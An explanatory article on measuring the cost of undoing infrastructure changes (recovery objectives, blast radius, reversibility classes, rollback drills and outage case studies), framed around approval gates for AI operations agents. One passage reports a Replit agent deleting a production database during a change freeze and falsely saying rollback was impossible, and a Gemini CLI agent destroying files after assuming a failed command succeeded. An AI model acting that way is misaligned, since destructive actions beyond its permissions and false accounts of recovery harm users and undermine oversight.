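# Measuring the Cost of Undoing Infrastructure Changes with Recovery Objectives, Blast Radius and Rollback Drills

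## What undo cost is and how it is expressed

Undo cost is the time, lost data, affected users, labour and lasting differences involved in reversing a change to a running computer system. Engineers have always dealt with it when a repair made matters worse. It is now a policy question because AI systems make some of these repairs, and companies often let them act without asking when an action counts as "reversible". That word covers both a setting that returns to its old value in ten seconds and a database that takes all night to restore.

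An operations agent is an AI system that diagnoses faults in running computer infrastructure and can make changes, called remediation actions, to repair them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells one called Ops Agent. It starts investigating when an alert or support ticket comes in, compares monitoring data with recent code changes and deployments, and proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for rolling it back. A person must approve the operation before it runs. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) has two modes. In Review mode it waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then checks whether the fix worked. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a web service's memory use reaches 94 per cent. There have been no recent deployments and a restart fixed the same problem before,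 so the agent restarts the service, and memory use drops to 42 per cent. The agent is not allowed to run delete commands in either mode.

All of this depends on the diagnosis, which agents often get wrong. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents with several models on 90 staged failures in live test systems. Depending on the pairing of agent and model, the agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1 and 72.6 per cent of the failures and repaired between 40.4 and 78.5 per cent. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones probably do better. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment, a schedule deliberately harsher than an ordinary hour of operations. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often found the faulty component but almost never finished a repair while the fault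 was still active. Tian and colleagues also point out that a repair may disrupt parts of the system that were working, and they count the actions that land outside the affected area.

After a wrong diagnosis, the original fault remains, and somebody also has to undo a change that did not help. An agent that is wrong one time in four may be acceptable if undoing its change takes twenty seconds on one machine, but one time in a hundred may be too often if undoing it loses an hour of customers' orders.

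### Recovery objectives are targets

Disaster recovery planners already have two numbers for this kind of loss, the recovery time objective (RTO) and the recovery point objective (RPO). *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) gives the definitions used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage a system's owner will accept for a business process. The RTO is the longest time that a part of the system can be unavailable before it unacceptably affects other parts, the business or the maximum tolerable downtime. The RTO normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because work remains after the machines come back. If a business can bear four hours without order processing and needs one hour to re-enter the backlog, its RTO can be three hours at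 most.

NIST defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before an outage to which data can be recovered. Engineers usually quote it as a duration, so an RPO of five minutes means that a recovery may lose at most the last five minutes of changes.

The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the field, *Security and resilience* (2025), also defines both terms. It defines the RTO as a time frame for resuming activities "at a specified minimum acceptable capacity", so a service that reaches the agreed minimum in that time has met its RTO. Measured recovery time is how long a recovery actually took, in a drill or a real incident, from the wrong action to verified normal service. It is a result rather than a target, and it is stricter than the RTO because it requires normal service.

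Both objectives state what an organisation wants from a recovery, which may differ from what it achieves. An organisation can have an RTO of one hour for years while its restores take five hours. Planners set an RTO by asking managers and process owners how much downtime they could tolerate, then weighing the cost of an outage against the cost of equipment that would shorten it. In NIST's example, which uses notional times, invoice processing may stay down for 72 hours and report preparation for 30. If an organisation cannot yet meet its RTO and the maximum downtime is fixed, NIST says planners should write a plan of action with milestones.

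NIST's text on the RPO is a little less clear. It first ties the RPO to the most recent backup, which makes it look like a fact about the system, but later treats it as the data loss a business process can tolerate. ISO notes that organisations typically use the RPO to decide how often to make backups, which supports the second reading because the tolerance is set before the backup schedule.

### The case for measuring recovery

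The argument for measuring and improving recovery goes back to recovery-oriented computing, a research programme from about 2001. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) cited a trade survey in which 65 per cent of internet sites had suffered an outage visible to customers within six months. They argued that failures of hardware, software and human operators are inevitable, and that designers had put too much effort into preventing them and too little into repair. They also observed that recovery code is hard to test and so is "often untested or buggy". They proposed running it regularly in the live environment, injecting faults on purpose, and putting operators through realistic "fire-drill" simulations.

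The programme soon became a joint effort with Stanford, and Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), gave the argument its arithmetic. Availability, the share of time a system works, is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A system that fails every 1,000 hours and takes one hour to recover is available 99.9 per cent of the time. Halving the recovery time does exactly as much for availability as doubling the time between failures.

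Recovery time also has the practical advantage of being measurable. Disk makers at the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, and a buyer would have needed many machines and many years to check the claim. Commercial databases took days at most to recover, so anyone could time them. Fox's group was also building a system-wide undo around a mail server so that administrators could reverse their mistakes. Fox expected this to let operators try things they otherwise wouldn't dare to. The case for giving a software agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to reverse is much the same.

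Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004) added in *Recovery-oriented computing* that recovery can itself fail, so they recommended several lines of defence. Any account of undo cost has to include this possibility, because an undo that takes two minutes but fails half the time will take longer than two minutes on average.

### Six things to write down

Engineers use two groups of terms to discuss the cost of an undo. The first concerns how far the damage spreads. The blast radius of an action is the number of tenants, hosts or services it affects if it goes wrong. A tenant is a customer whose data and traffic share infrastructure with other customers, and a host is a physical or virtual machine that the service runs on. Some companies keep the blast radius small by dividing a service into cells, self-contained copies that each serve only some of the tenants, so that a mistake in one cell need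 not affect the others. AWS lists reasoning about blast radius among the tasks its agent performs when reviewing a code change.

The other group concerns practice. The rollback path is everything needed to return a system to its earlier version or state: code, saved data, permissions and the steps to follow. A rollback drill is a planned, timed run of that path when no incident requires it. ISO defines a drill more generally as repetitive training in a designed activity. That definition doesn't mention timing, but timing is a main purpose of a drill that measures undo cost. A game day is a wider exercise in which staff respond to a failure that colleagues caused or simulated on purpose. In a chaos experiment, engineers inject a fault under controlled conditions to test a stated prediction, such as that the service will keep taking orders if one database server fails.

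With these terms it is possible to write undo cost down as a record with five entries and a probability.

- Time: the measured recovery time, in minutes or seconds.
- Data lost: how much recent data the undo fails to bring back, again expressed as time. Forty seconds of lost orders is a typical form.
- Tenants and hosts reached, counting the undo as well as the action, because the undo may restart machines that the action left alone. Multiplying tenants by minutes gives tenant-minutes: 100 tenants without normal service for three minutes make 300.
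- Labour: the working time of everyone who has to take part, including the person who gets out of bed to approve the restore.
- Lasting differences: whatever is still not as it was after the undo has finished. An e-mail that told customers their order had failed stays in their inboxes.
- The chance that the undo fails, given as failures out of attempts. "None in 3" and "none in 300" are both zero per cent, and only one of them is reassuring.

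Each entry has its own unit, so totaling the entries requires deciding how many minutes of engineers' time equal a lost order. Companies may well want to decide this, but it is a decision about values and should come after the measuring.

### An invented order service

An invented example shows how the record works. A company runs an order service for 2,000 tenants, most of them small online shops. It has divided the service into 20 cells, each with 100 tenants and 60 hosts, for a total of 1,200 hosts. An operations agent watches the service and is technically able to take four actions.

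It can revert a configuration value, such as a time limit that someone changed that morning. It can drain one cell, steering traffic away so that the cell's hosts stop receiving requests. It can promote a database replica, which turns a standby copy that follows the main database into the main one. Four cells share this database, so the promotion affects 400 tenants. Finally, it can drop a database column, which deletes one field and its data from every row of a table.

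The company has run no drills yet, so its record is blank.

| Remediation action | Time | Data lost | Tenants and hosts reached | Labour | Lasting differences | Chance the undo fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert a configuration value | | | | | | |
| Drain one cell | | | | | | |
| Promote the shared database replica | | | | | | |
| Drop a database column | | | | | | |

The set-up alone gives a few hints about undo cost. The replica may lag slightly behind the main database, so promoting it could lose the newest orders. Recovering the dropped column would take a backup that someone knows can be restored. These hints are not enough to fill in an entry, but most companies that call an action reversible have probably gone no further.

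### What a label leaves out

A simpler approach replaces the whole table with a yes-or-no label for whether a change is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that uses this label. Isolating an e-mail or cutting off a live session counts as reversible, while wiping data or destroying a credential counts as irreversible, and the agent can carry out only reversible actions when it works autonomously. The rule is easy to enforce, and the design also requires a reversal script for every proposed action. In the order service, however, the configuration value, the drain and the promotion would most likely all be labelled "reversible", although the promotion affects 400 tenants and may cause them to lose orders. The dropped database column would be labelled "irreversible" even if the company had a good backup and could spare an hour to restore it.

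Labels can also be wrong. Vanlightly, in *Remediation* (2025), recounts how an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes, then told him that rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and got his data back. In Vanlightly's second case, an action that is normally easy to reverse could not be undone. Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent could not restore them, even though a move can in principle be undone. This is why *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study that sorts agent actions into reversibility classes, calls the existence of an undo command insufficient grounds for autonomy.

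A finer scale helps less than one might expect, because an action can be impossible to reverse and still cause little disruption. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each type of action a reversibility score r between 0 and 1, calibrated on 30 hand-labelled recoveries: 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, 0.20 for a drain and 0.10 for a restart. The restart score mixes reversibility with disruption. It is fair in the sense that nobody can un-restart a server, but a sample approval request in Microsoft's documentation puts the downtime from a restart at only 30 to 60 seconds.

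The system then combines r with the blast radius B to get a rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered in the same incident, and the agent acts alone if RC is at least 0.6. Suppose the order service used this formula and measured blast radius in tenants. If draining a cell, which affects 100 tenants, has the largest blast radius of the options, its RC is 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 and a human has to review it. If the replica promotion, which affects 400 tenants, is then added to the options, the drain's RC rises to 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80 and the agent may go ahead with the drain, although neither the drain nor the cost of undoing it has changed.

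## Decide what an undo must restore

To time an undo, engineers must first decide when it is finished. Suppose the agent in the invented order service changes a time limit that was fine, and an engineer changes it back. The command returns at once, the hosts pick up the old value a little later, and the requests that failed in between take even longer to clear. An engineer could reasonably treat any of these moments as the end of the undo, and each gives a different recovery time.

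The strictest end point is identical state, in which everything the action changed has its old value again. A company may instead accept an equivalent state after compensation, a further action that produces an acceptable result without restoring the original state. For example, if a fault charges a shopper twice, a refund returns the money, but the bank statement still shows the second charge and the refund. The loosest end point is normal service with a lasting difference that the people responsible know about and have accepted. A gap in the order numbers is usually such a difference.

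### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) uses these distinctions to define five classes for the tools that AI agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. For each class, it suggests a limit on what an agent may do alone.

| Class | Name | What recovery involves | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
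| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the old state exists, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
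| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, class R1, has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy from before the action. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state on its own. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can meet only the first requirement. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a case that fails the last one, in which a rollback restores a code repository but a message the agent sent stays public. The replica promotion in the order service would fail the same requirement within seconds, because shoppers place orders on the promoted database and receive confirmations.

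The classes are rather coarse for infrastructure. R3 covers every change to availability, however brief, so draining a cell and promoting a replica would probably both need approval each time, and the class would not help the company tell them apart. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes availability changes with recoveries that need a human.

The classes are also hard to assign consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, then compared them with the safety hints that come with many tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The hints led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, about a quarter. That class was more cautious than the draft label in 85 cases and less cautious in 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints can express R2, but following the hints would have let 20 tools run without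 the approval that the draft labels require.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them and agreed with the draft label for 75. Disagreement was worst for R1, the class that lets an agent change something and report it afterwards. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1. Sufi confirmed that label for one and moved most of the others to R2 or R3.

The paper points out that this comparison does not measure how accurate the labels are. Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, and there is little reason to treat either set of labels as correct. Still, two passes by the same small team agreed only half of the time, partly because they were based on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Engineers at another company would probably agree no more often if nobody wrote these assumptions down.

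A tool's name does not always show which class it belongs to. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain form field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

The classes did not reduce the demand on human attention either. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on the classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have prompted a person 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that prompts before every write. In separate recordings of attacks, the gate would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that they could identify, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. The entire gain came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

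### Later work has to survive

Waghmare and Sufi also ran experiments, more useful for planning a drill, in which they carried out the undo and examined what was left. In the file tests, an agent edited a small text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and a recovery procedure then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases where there was one. A more cautious procedure restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent, and otherwise left the file to a person. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. It deferred to a person when both had changed the same line.

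Two of the failures involved Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. The documented way to undo a commit, Git's term for a saved set of changes, is a soft reset. In one failure, the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, and the reset restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. In the other, a colleague had committed after the agent, so resetting by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

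In SQLite, a small database, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that only compares the state before the change with the state after the undo would have passed.

A check that compares the database with its starting state can also reject a correct undo. In another test, the agent changed a value in one row, and someone later changed a different row. The undo restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. It removed the mistake and kept the later change, so the database rightly differed from its starting state.

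A drill therefore has to check separately that the mistake is gone and that legitimate work done after the mistake is still there. A drill on an idle test system can check only the first, because there is no later work to lose.

The experiments were small, with two or four short synthetic texts per scenario, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. The results show that these losses can happen, but not how often. The colleague's edit also always came after the agent's and before the undo, so the experiments didn't cover a customer writing while the undo is running, which would usually happen in a busy order service.

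*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003), a paper from recovery-oriented computing, describes a mail-server undo that keeps later work by replaying it. A program between the server and its users logs each request, such as delivering or deleting a message. To undo a mistake, the operator rewinds everything on disk to an earlier point, repairs the problem and replays the logged requests. Because the log records what users asked for rather than what the faulty system did, a message that a broken spam filter threw away is delivered during the replay. The same code handles requests in normal operation and in a replay, which helps expose its bugs before an emergency.

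But replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the operator repairs the spam filter, a message that somebody read in the morning may be gone in the afternoon. The software checks for such inconsistencies and compensates for them in application-specific ways. Compensating would be harder for an order service, because replaying an order could charge a card again or sell something no longer in stock.

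### Removing the cause may not restore service

A service can have all its data and old settings back and still not work. One reason is a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause has disappeared. Typically, a server slows down, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra requests keep the server slow. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave engineers a common framework for these failures.

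*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests from memory raises the capacity to 3,000. If an agent wrongly clears the cache, all 3,000 requests reach the database each second. Most time out, and their answers are never cached. The cache is available again but stays nearly empty, so the database stays overloaded.

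Huang and colleagues collected 22 such failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports and a case from Twitter. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration or code, and hidden bugs. Engineers often rolled back, but that was often not enough. In April 2011, for example, a network configuration change set off an AWS outage that lasted almost 67 hours. Besides rolling the change back, engineers had to alter policies, turn requests away and add capacity.

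The paper gives a condition under which a system is sure to recover once the trigger is gone. Its normal load has to be below

Cstable = Cnorm / (wL × wC)

where Cnorm is the system's normal capacity, wL is the most by which the feedback can multiply the load, and wC is the most by which it can divide the capacity. If clients retry a failed request at most twice, one request becomes at most three, so wL is 3. A service that can handle 3,000 requests a second, and whose capacity does not shrink under stress, is then safe below 1,000. Above that it may or may not recover, depending on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts. If clients retry without limit, there is no safe load.

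Huang and colleagues also caused such a failure on purpose, in a database with three copies that was serving about 6,200 requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer before retrying, up to four times. When the researchers cut the main copy's processor time by 80 per cent for ten seconds and then restored it, the database did not recover in a 500-second run. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, and when it lasted ten seconds but the load was about 30 per cent lower.

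The exact thresholds come from one small test system that the researchers deliberately loaded close to its limit. But in any system of this kind, a slow undo may fail where a fast one would have worked. A drill may also pass in a quiet hour even though the same undo would leave the service overloaded at the busiest time of day. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose combining mathematical models with simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable, which could help a company choose the load for its drills.

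Removing extra load may not be enough to restore a service. At Twitter, a load test sent a core service into a metastable failure. A growing queue of requests used up memory, and clearing memory slowed the work further. Operators returned the load to its pre-test level, but the success rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

The choice of end point can change the recorded recovery time several-fold. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports errors in DynamoDB, a database service, from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:40 a.m. the next morning. The whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. Recovery took just under three hours if measured to the end of the database errors, and about fourteen and a half hours if measured to the end of the whole event. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems with EC2, Amazon's service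 for renting virtual machines, got worse after DynamoDB recovered.

### Checking in advance whether an undo exists

A drill needs an undo to run. In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) set out to build an undo system for Amazon's cloud that computes whether a change can be undone. They found that undoing the steps in reverse order does not always work. Suppose an administrator changes an auto-scaling rule, which controls how many machines run, and the rule starts extra machines. Shutting those machines down doesn't help while the rule is in force, because it starts new ones.

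One undo system recorded the state of machines, disks and addresses at a checkpoint. To return to that state, it used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of operations leading from the current state to the recorded one. Because real deletion cannot be reversed, the system only marked a resource as deleted until the administrator confirmed.

The next step was to check whether an operation can be undone before anyone runs it. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) explain in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* that an administrator may want a warning before using an operation that has no undo. This check also requires deciding what the undo must restore. Restarting a stopped virtual machine, for example, may not fully undo the stop, because the machine can come back with a different network address. The administrator therefore lists the properties that must be restorable.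 Someone who changes the number of web servers can leave out their creation times.

For each operation, the checker goes through the situations in which someone might use it, works out the possible results and searches for a way to undo each one. If it finds none, it reports the operation and the reason. Weber and colleagues ran the checker on 35 operations, which produced 1,330 planning problems, and it finished in 11 seconds.

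Weber and colleagues described a positive result as a formal guarantee. Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, conceded in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016) that this was too strong. The earlier checker used a shortcut to keep the number of situations manageable, so nobody can be certain from its results that an operation is undoable. Any such guarantee also covers only what is in the model. For example, adding a replica to a database server passed the 2013 check, but the model included machines and disks without their contents. The check could therefore confirm that a database server can return to its old role without detecting that a day's orders would disappear.

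Daum and colleagues also defined a weaker goal than exact undo, which is to reach a state at least as good as the original. In their models, a state qualifies if every fact that was true before is true again, even if other facts have also become true. This works where extra facts do no harm, but in an order service an extra fact could be a duplicate order that somebody has to pay for.

The service that carries out an action could instead report the conditions for undoing it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as part of a design for a command line in which a language model writes scripts from plain-language requests. Developers would supply an undo routine with each operation. Each reply from the service would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline. For example, a cloud provider might agree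 to reverse an action but not to refund the payment.

When one service calls others, it would return the earliest undo deadline among theirs and its own. If an action relies on a database that can undo a change for a day and a message queue that can recall a message for ten minutes, the undo window for the whole action is ten minutes. For a replica promotion, the window might last until someone wipes the original database to reuse the machine.

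An undo can meet its deadline and still do damage. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of installing one software package and then a second that depends on it. Undoing only the first installation breaks the second. They expect that detecting such conflicts would require extensive tracing of what each program reads. The undo context is still only a proposal, and current agents give little of this information. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described how the agent uses its tools and only 2 clearly described recovery. Companies may have recovery procedures they do not publish.

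### A completion test for the replica promotion

Suppose the agent in the order service wrongly concludes that the main database has failed and promotes the replica. Four cells with 400 tenants now write to the promoted replica. The original database is healthy, and it may hold a few orders that never reached the replica. The quickest undo is to point the four cells back at the original. That database would look just as it did before the promotion, so every order written since then would be missing.

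The company therefore writes a completion test before its first drill. Like the rest of the order service, the test is invented.

1. The original database accepts writes from all four cells, the promoted copy accepts none, and a replica is following the original again.
2. Every order that a shopper received a confirmation for, before or after the promotion, is in the original database exactly once and in a form the service can read. Staff check this against a log of confirmations that the company keeps outside both databases, and list any order they cannot recover.
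3. Every shopper who paid twice for an order has a refund.
4. Error rates, response times and retries for all 400 tenants are in their usual range under normal traffic, with no temporary limits on requests, and stay there for a period that the company chose before the drill.
5. An engineer has listed the remaining differences, and the owner of the service has accepted them in writing.

The list of differences might include two orders with the same number, one from each database. Staff resolve this by renumbering one order and writing to the shop. If staff cannot recover an order, they record it as lost data instead of adding it to the list.

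The clock starts when the agent promotes the replica and stops when the last check passes. If the team gives up and rebuilds the database from a backup, the company counts the drill as a failed undo and still records how long it took.

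## Measure recovery time and data loss against their objectives

Once it has written a completion test, the company that runs the invented order service can start its drills. Its objective for reversing a wrong replica promotion is 15 minutes, and the slowest drill so far took 90. The team also records when each stage ended, to find out where the other 75 minutes went.

### Time each stage

An undo has seven stages: noticing the error, deciding to reverse it, gaining access, executing the reversal, restoring or resynchronising data, warming up and verifying. The order service's team timed execution and resynchronisation together because a single script copies the missing orders to the original database and then switches the four cells back.

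| Stage | Ends when | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | An engineer realises that the promotion was wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Decide | The engineer on call chooses to reverse it | 4 | 10 |
| Gain access | The engineer has permission to change the production databases | 3 | 13 |
| Execute and resynchronise | The original database has the missing orders and takes writes again | 55 | 68 |
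| Warm up | Response times are back in their usual range | 12 | 80 |
| Verify | The completion test passes | 10 | 90 |

A wrong promotion is hard to notice because the promoted database accepts orders and the agent reports that it has fixed the fault. The first sign of trouble may be a shop asking where an order went. The original database takes a while to warm up because it has been idle for an hour and its memory no longer holds the rows that shoppers request most.

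Thirteen minutes pass before anyone changes anything, which leaves two minutes of the 15-minute objective for the undo. Buying a faster way to copy data would not be enough, because the other stages would add up to 35 minutes even if resynchronisation took no time. The company has to shorten several stages or admit that it cannot recover in 15 minutes.

The shops can take orders on the promoted copy for most of the 90 minutes, although that copy has no standby and fails the completion test. If the company uses a looser end point and stops the clock when the original database takes writes again, the stage times give an undo of 68 minutes, which is still far too long.

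A vendor's failover or restore time usually covers only the execute stage, from the command until the database accepts connections. The vendor can't know how long a customer will take to notice a mistake or find someone with the right permissions, and warm-up time depends on the customer's traffic. An RTO should cover more than the execute stage, but planners tend to set it with a server failure in mind, which triggers alarms at once. They may leave out the minutes between a wrong action causing harm and someone noticing.

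### Where the time went at GitHub and Google

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had an incident very similar to a wrong replica promotion, though no AI was involved. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the connection between its main US East Coast data centre and a network hub for 43 seconds. In that time, failover software began promoting databases on the West Coast. When the connection came back, each coast had writes that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back.

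| Time since the connection failed | Progress of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Monitoring systems raise alerts |
| 10 minutes | Engineers know that many databases are in an unexpected arrangement |
| 1 h 13 min | Engineers start on a plan to restore from backups and resynchronise |
| 7 h 59 min | Several databases are back on the East Coast; larger ones are still restoring |
| 12 h 20 min | All main databases are on the East Coast again, but many replicas are hours behind |
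| 17 h 32 min | The replicas have caught up |
| 24 h 11 min | GitHub has worked through its backlog and checked its systems |

GitHub noticed the problem within minutes but took most of a day to restore the data. It had to transfer several terabytes of backups from a remote storage service, and unpacking, checking and loading the files took even longer than the transfer. GitHub tested this procedure at least daily and knew roughly how long it would take, but it had never needed to rebuild a whole database cluster that way.

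GitHub's forecast for the next step was much less accurate. Eight hours in, engineers estimated they needed two more, because they assumed the replicas would keep catching up at a steady rate. Then people in Europe and the United States started work, the databases had more new writes, and at one point the replicas were falling further behind. The replicas caught up after nine and a half hours, once GitHub had added more of them to share the load.

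At Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, engineers found the fix quickly, but one region was slow to recover. The times come from Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a customer whose checkout suffered, copied onto its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A policy change containing blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within quota. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The developers had given the faulty code an off switch, which was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out within 40.

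Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, such as us-central1, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, much like the metastable failures in the previous section. Google had to slow the restarts and redirect some traffic, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A drill in a small region would have shown almost none of this overload.

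As in the DynamoDB outage, the total recovery time depends on the end point chosen. thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025) reposts a preliminary statement giving the incident's length as three hours, with after-effects of up to an hour in some products and longer in a few. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) includes an update from almost two hours in, when the underlying system had recovered everywhere except us-central1 but customers were still having trouble with individual products.

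The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. They took much longer to notice the outage than the two minutes Google took.

GitHub and Google wrote these accounts because the incidents were so severe. The accounts are good evidence of which stages can run long, but they don't reliably show how often that happens.

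### Three sources of data loss

An undo can lose data because a replica is behind, because the newest backup is old, or because nobody noticed the damage until every recent copy contained it. The amount lost is calculated differently in each case.

Replication lag is the delay before a write on the main database reaches the replica. The order service's shared database takes 50 writes a second. If the replica is 8 seconds behind when the agent promotes it, it lacks

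50 × 8 = 400 writes.

Those writes are lost if the original database has really failed. Otherwise, staff can copy them across, although matching them to shops and shoppers may take a lot of manual work. The company should count both writes and orders, because one order can involve several writes, for example to the stock count and the payment record.

The lag at the moment of promotion is what matters, and it is probably worse than usual. Agents promote replicas when something is going wrong, and the same problem often slows replication. GitLab, another host for software projects, had an outage in 2017. That evening, a replica fell so far behind under heavy load that replication stopped. The average lag over a quiet month would not have reflected this.

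Switching back can lose far more than the promotion did. If an engineer points the four cells back at the original database after 30 minutes, without copying anything first, the service loses

50 × 30 × 60 = 90,000 writes.

Switching back recovers the original 400 writes but loses 90,000 others. At a steady rate of writes, a plain switch back loses less data than leaving the promotion in place only if it happens within 8 seconds of the promotion. No human will react that fast, so anyone who reverses a promotion has to deal with two sets of data.

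Backups have a simpler limit. With hourly snapshots, a database that is destroyed just before the next snapshot loses almost an hour of writes. Corruption is worse, because a damaged database keeps running and the company keeps copying it. Say the service takes a snapshot at 9:00, an agent's change starts writing wrong prices at 9:59, and someone notices at 12:59. The snapshots from 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 all contain wrong prices. The last clean copy is from 9:00 and is nearly four hours old. In general,

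age of the last clean copy ≤ backup interval + time until someone notices.

Four hours at 50 writes a second is 720,000 writes. A company that takes hourly snapshots to meet a one-hour RPO has therefore assumed, perhaps without realising it, that it will notice corruption at once. Replicas don't protect against corruption either, because they copy bad writes along with good ones, which is why Google's blank fields reached every region in seconds.

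The company also has to keep its backups long enough to still have a clean copy when it notices corruption. Railway's *Backups*, a cloud host's documentation page, describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If a customer uses all three schedules and notices corruption after ten days, every daily copy contains it, and the newest clean weekly copy may be 17 days old. A customer with only the daily schedule has no clean copy left.

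Staff can sometimes keep data newer than the clean copy. If the agent drops a database column, they can restore an old snapshot next to the live database and copy back only the missing field. Orders placed since the snapshot keep all their other data. If the company keeps a continuous archive of changes, staff can also rebuild the database as it was just before the damage, so the amount of data lost depends much less on the time between backups. Both methods take longer than loading a snapshot, and a drill should time the one staff would use.

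### Backups that existed on paper

All of these calculations assume that the backups work. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when most of them did not. An engineer trying to repair the broken replica deleted the database directory on the primary server by mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

In principle, GitLab had several ways to recover a database. It scheduled a full export every day, but the export tool was built for version 9.2 of the database software and GitLab ran 9.6, so the tool stopped with an error each time. The error messages went out by e-mail, but the receiving mail server rejected them. When engineers looked for the exports, the storage was empty. GitLab took disk snapshots of its file servers but had never turned them on for the database servers, because it assumed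 that the other backups were enough. Engineers could not recover the data from the replica because they had just wiped it to rebuild it.

That left the snapshots GitLab used to fill its test environment. One was almost 24 hours old, and the other was about six hours old and existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that afternoon.

The test environment ran on cheap, slow disks, limited to around 60 megabits a second, and copying the data back took about 18 hours. At that speed, 18 hours is enough to copy a little under 500 GB. Anyone who knew the size of the database and the speed of the disks could have estimated the restore time beforehand. The copy also lacked webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other programs about an event, because GitLab removes them from test data, so engineers had to recover them separately.

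GitLab lost the database changes users had made since 17:20 UTC. Its account gives the end of that period as midnight in one place and 23:30 in another, so the loss covered either 6 hours 40 minutes or 6 hours 10 minutes. GitLab estimates that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived, so GitLab used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests. Engineers also permanently raised the database's counters by 100,000 so that no new record would reuse a lost record's number.

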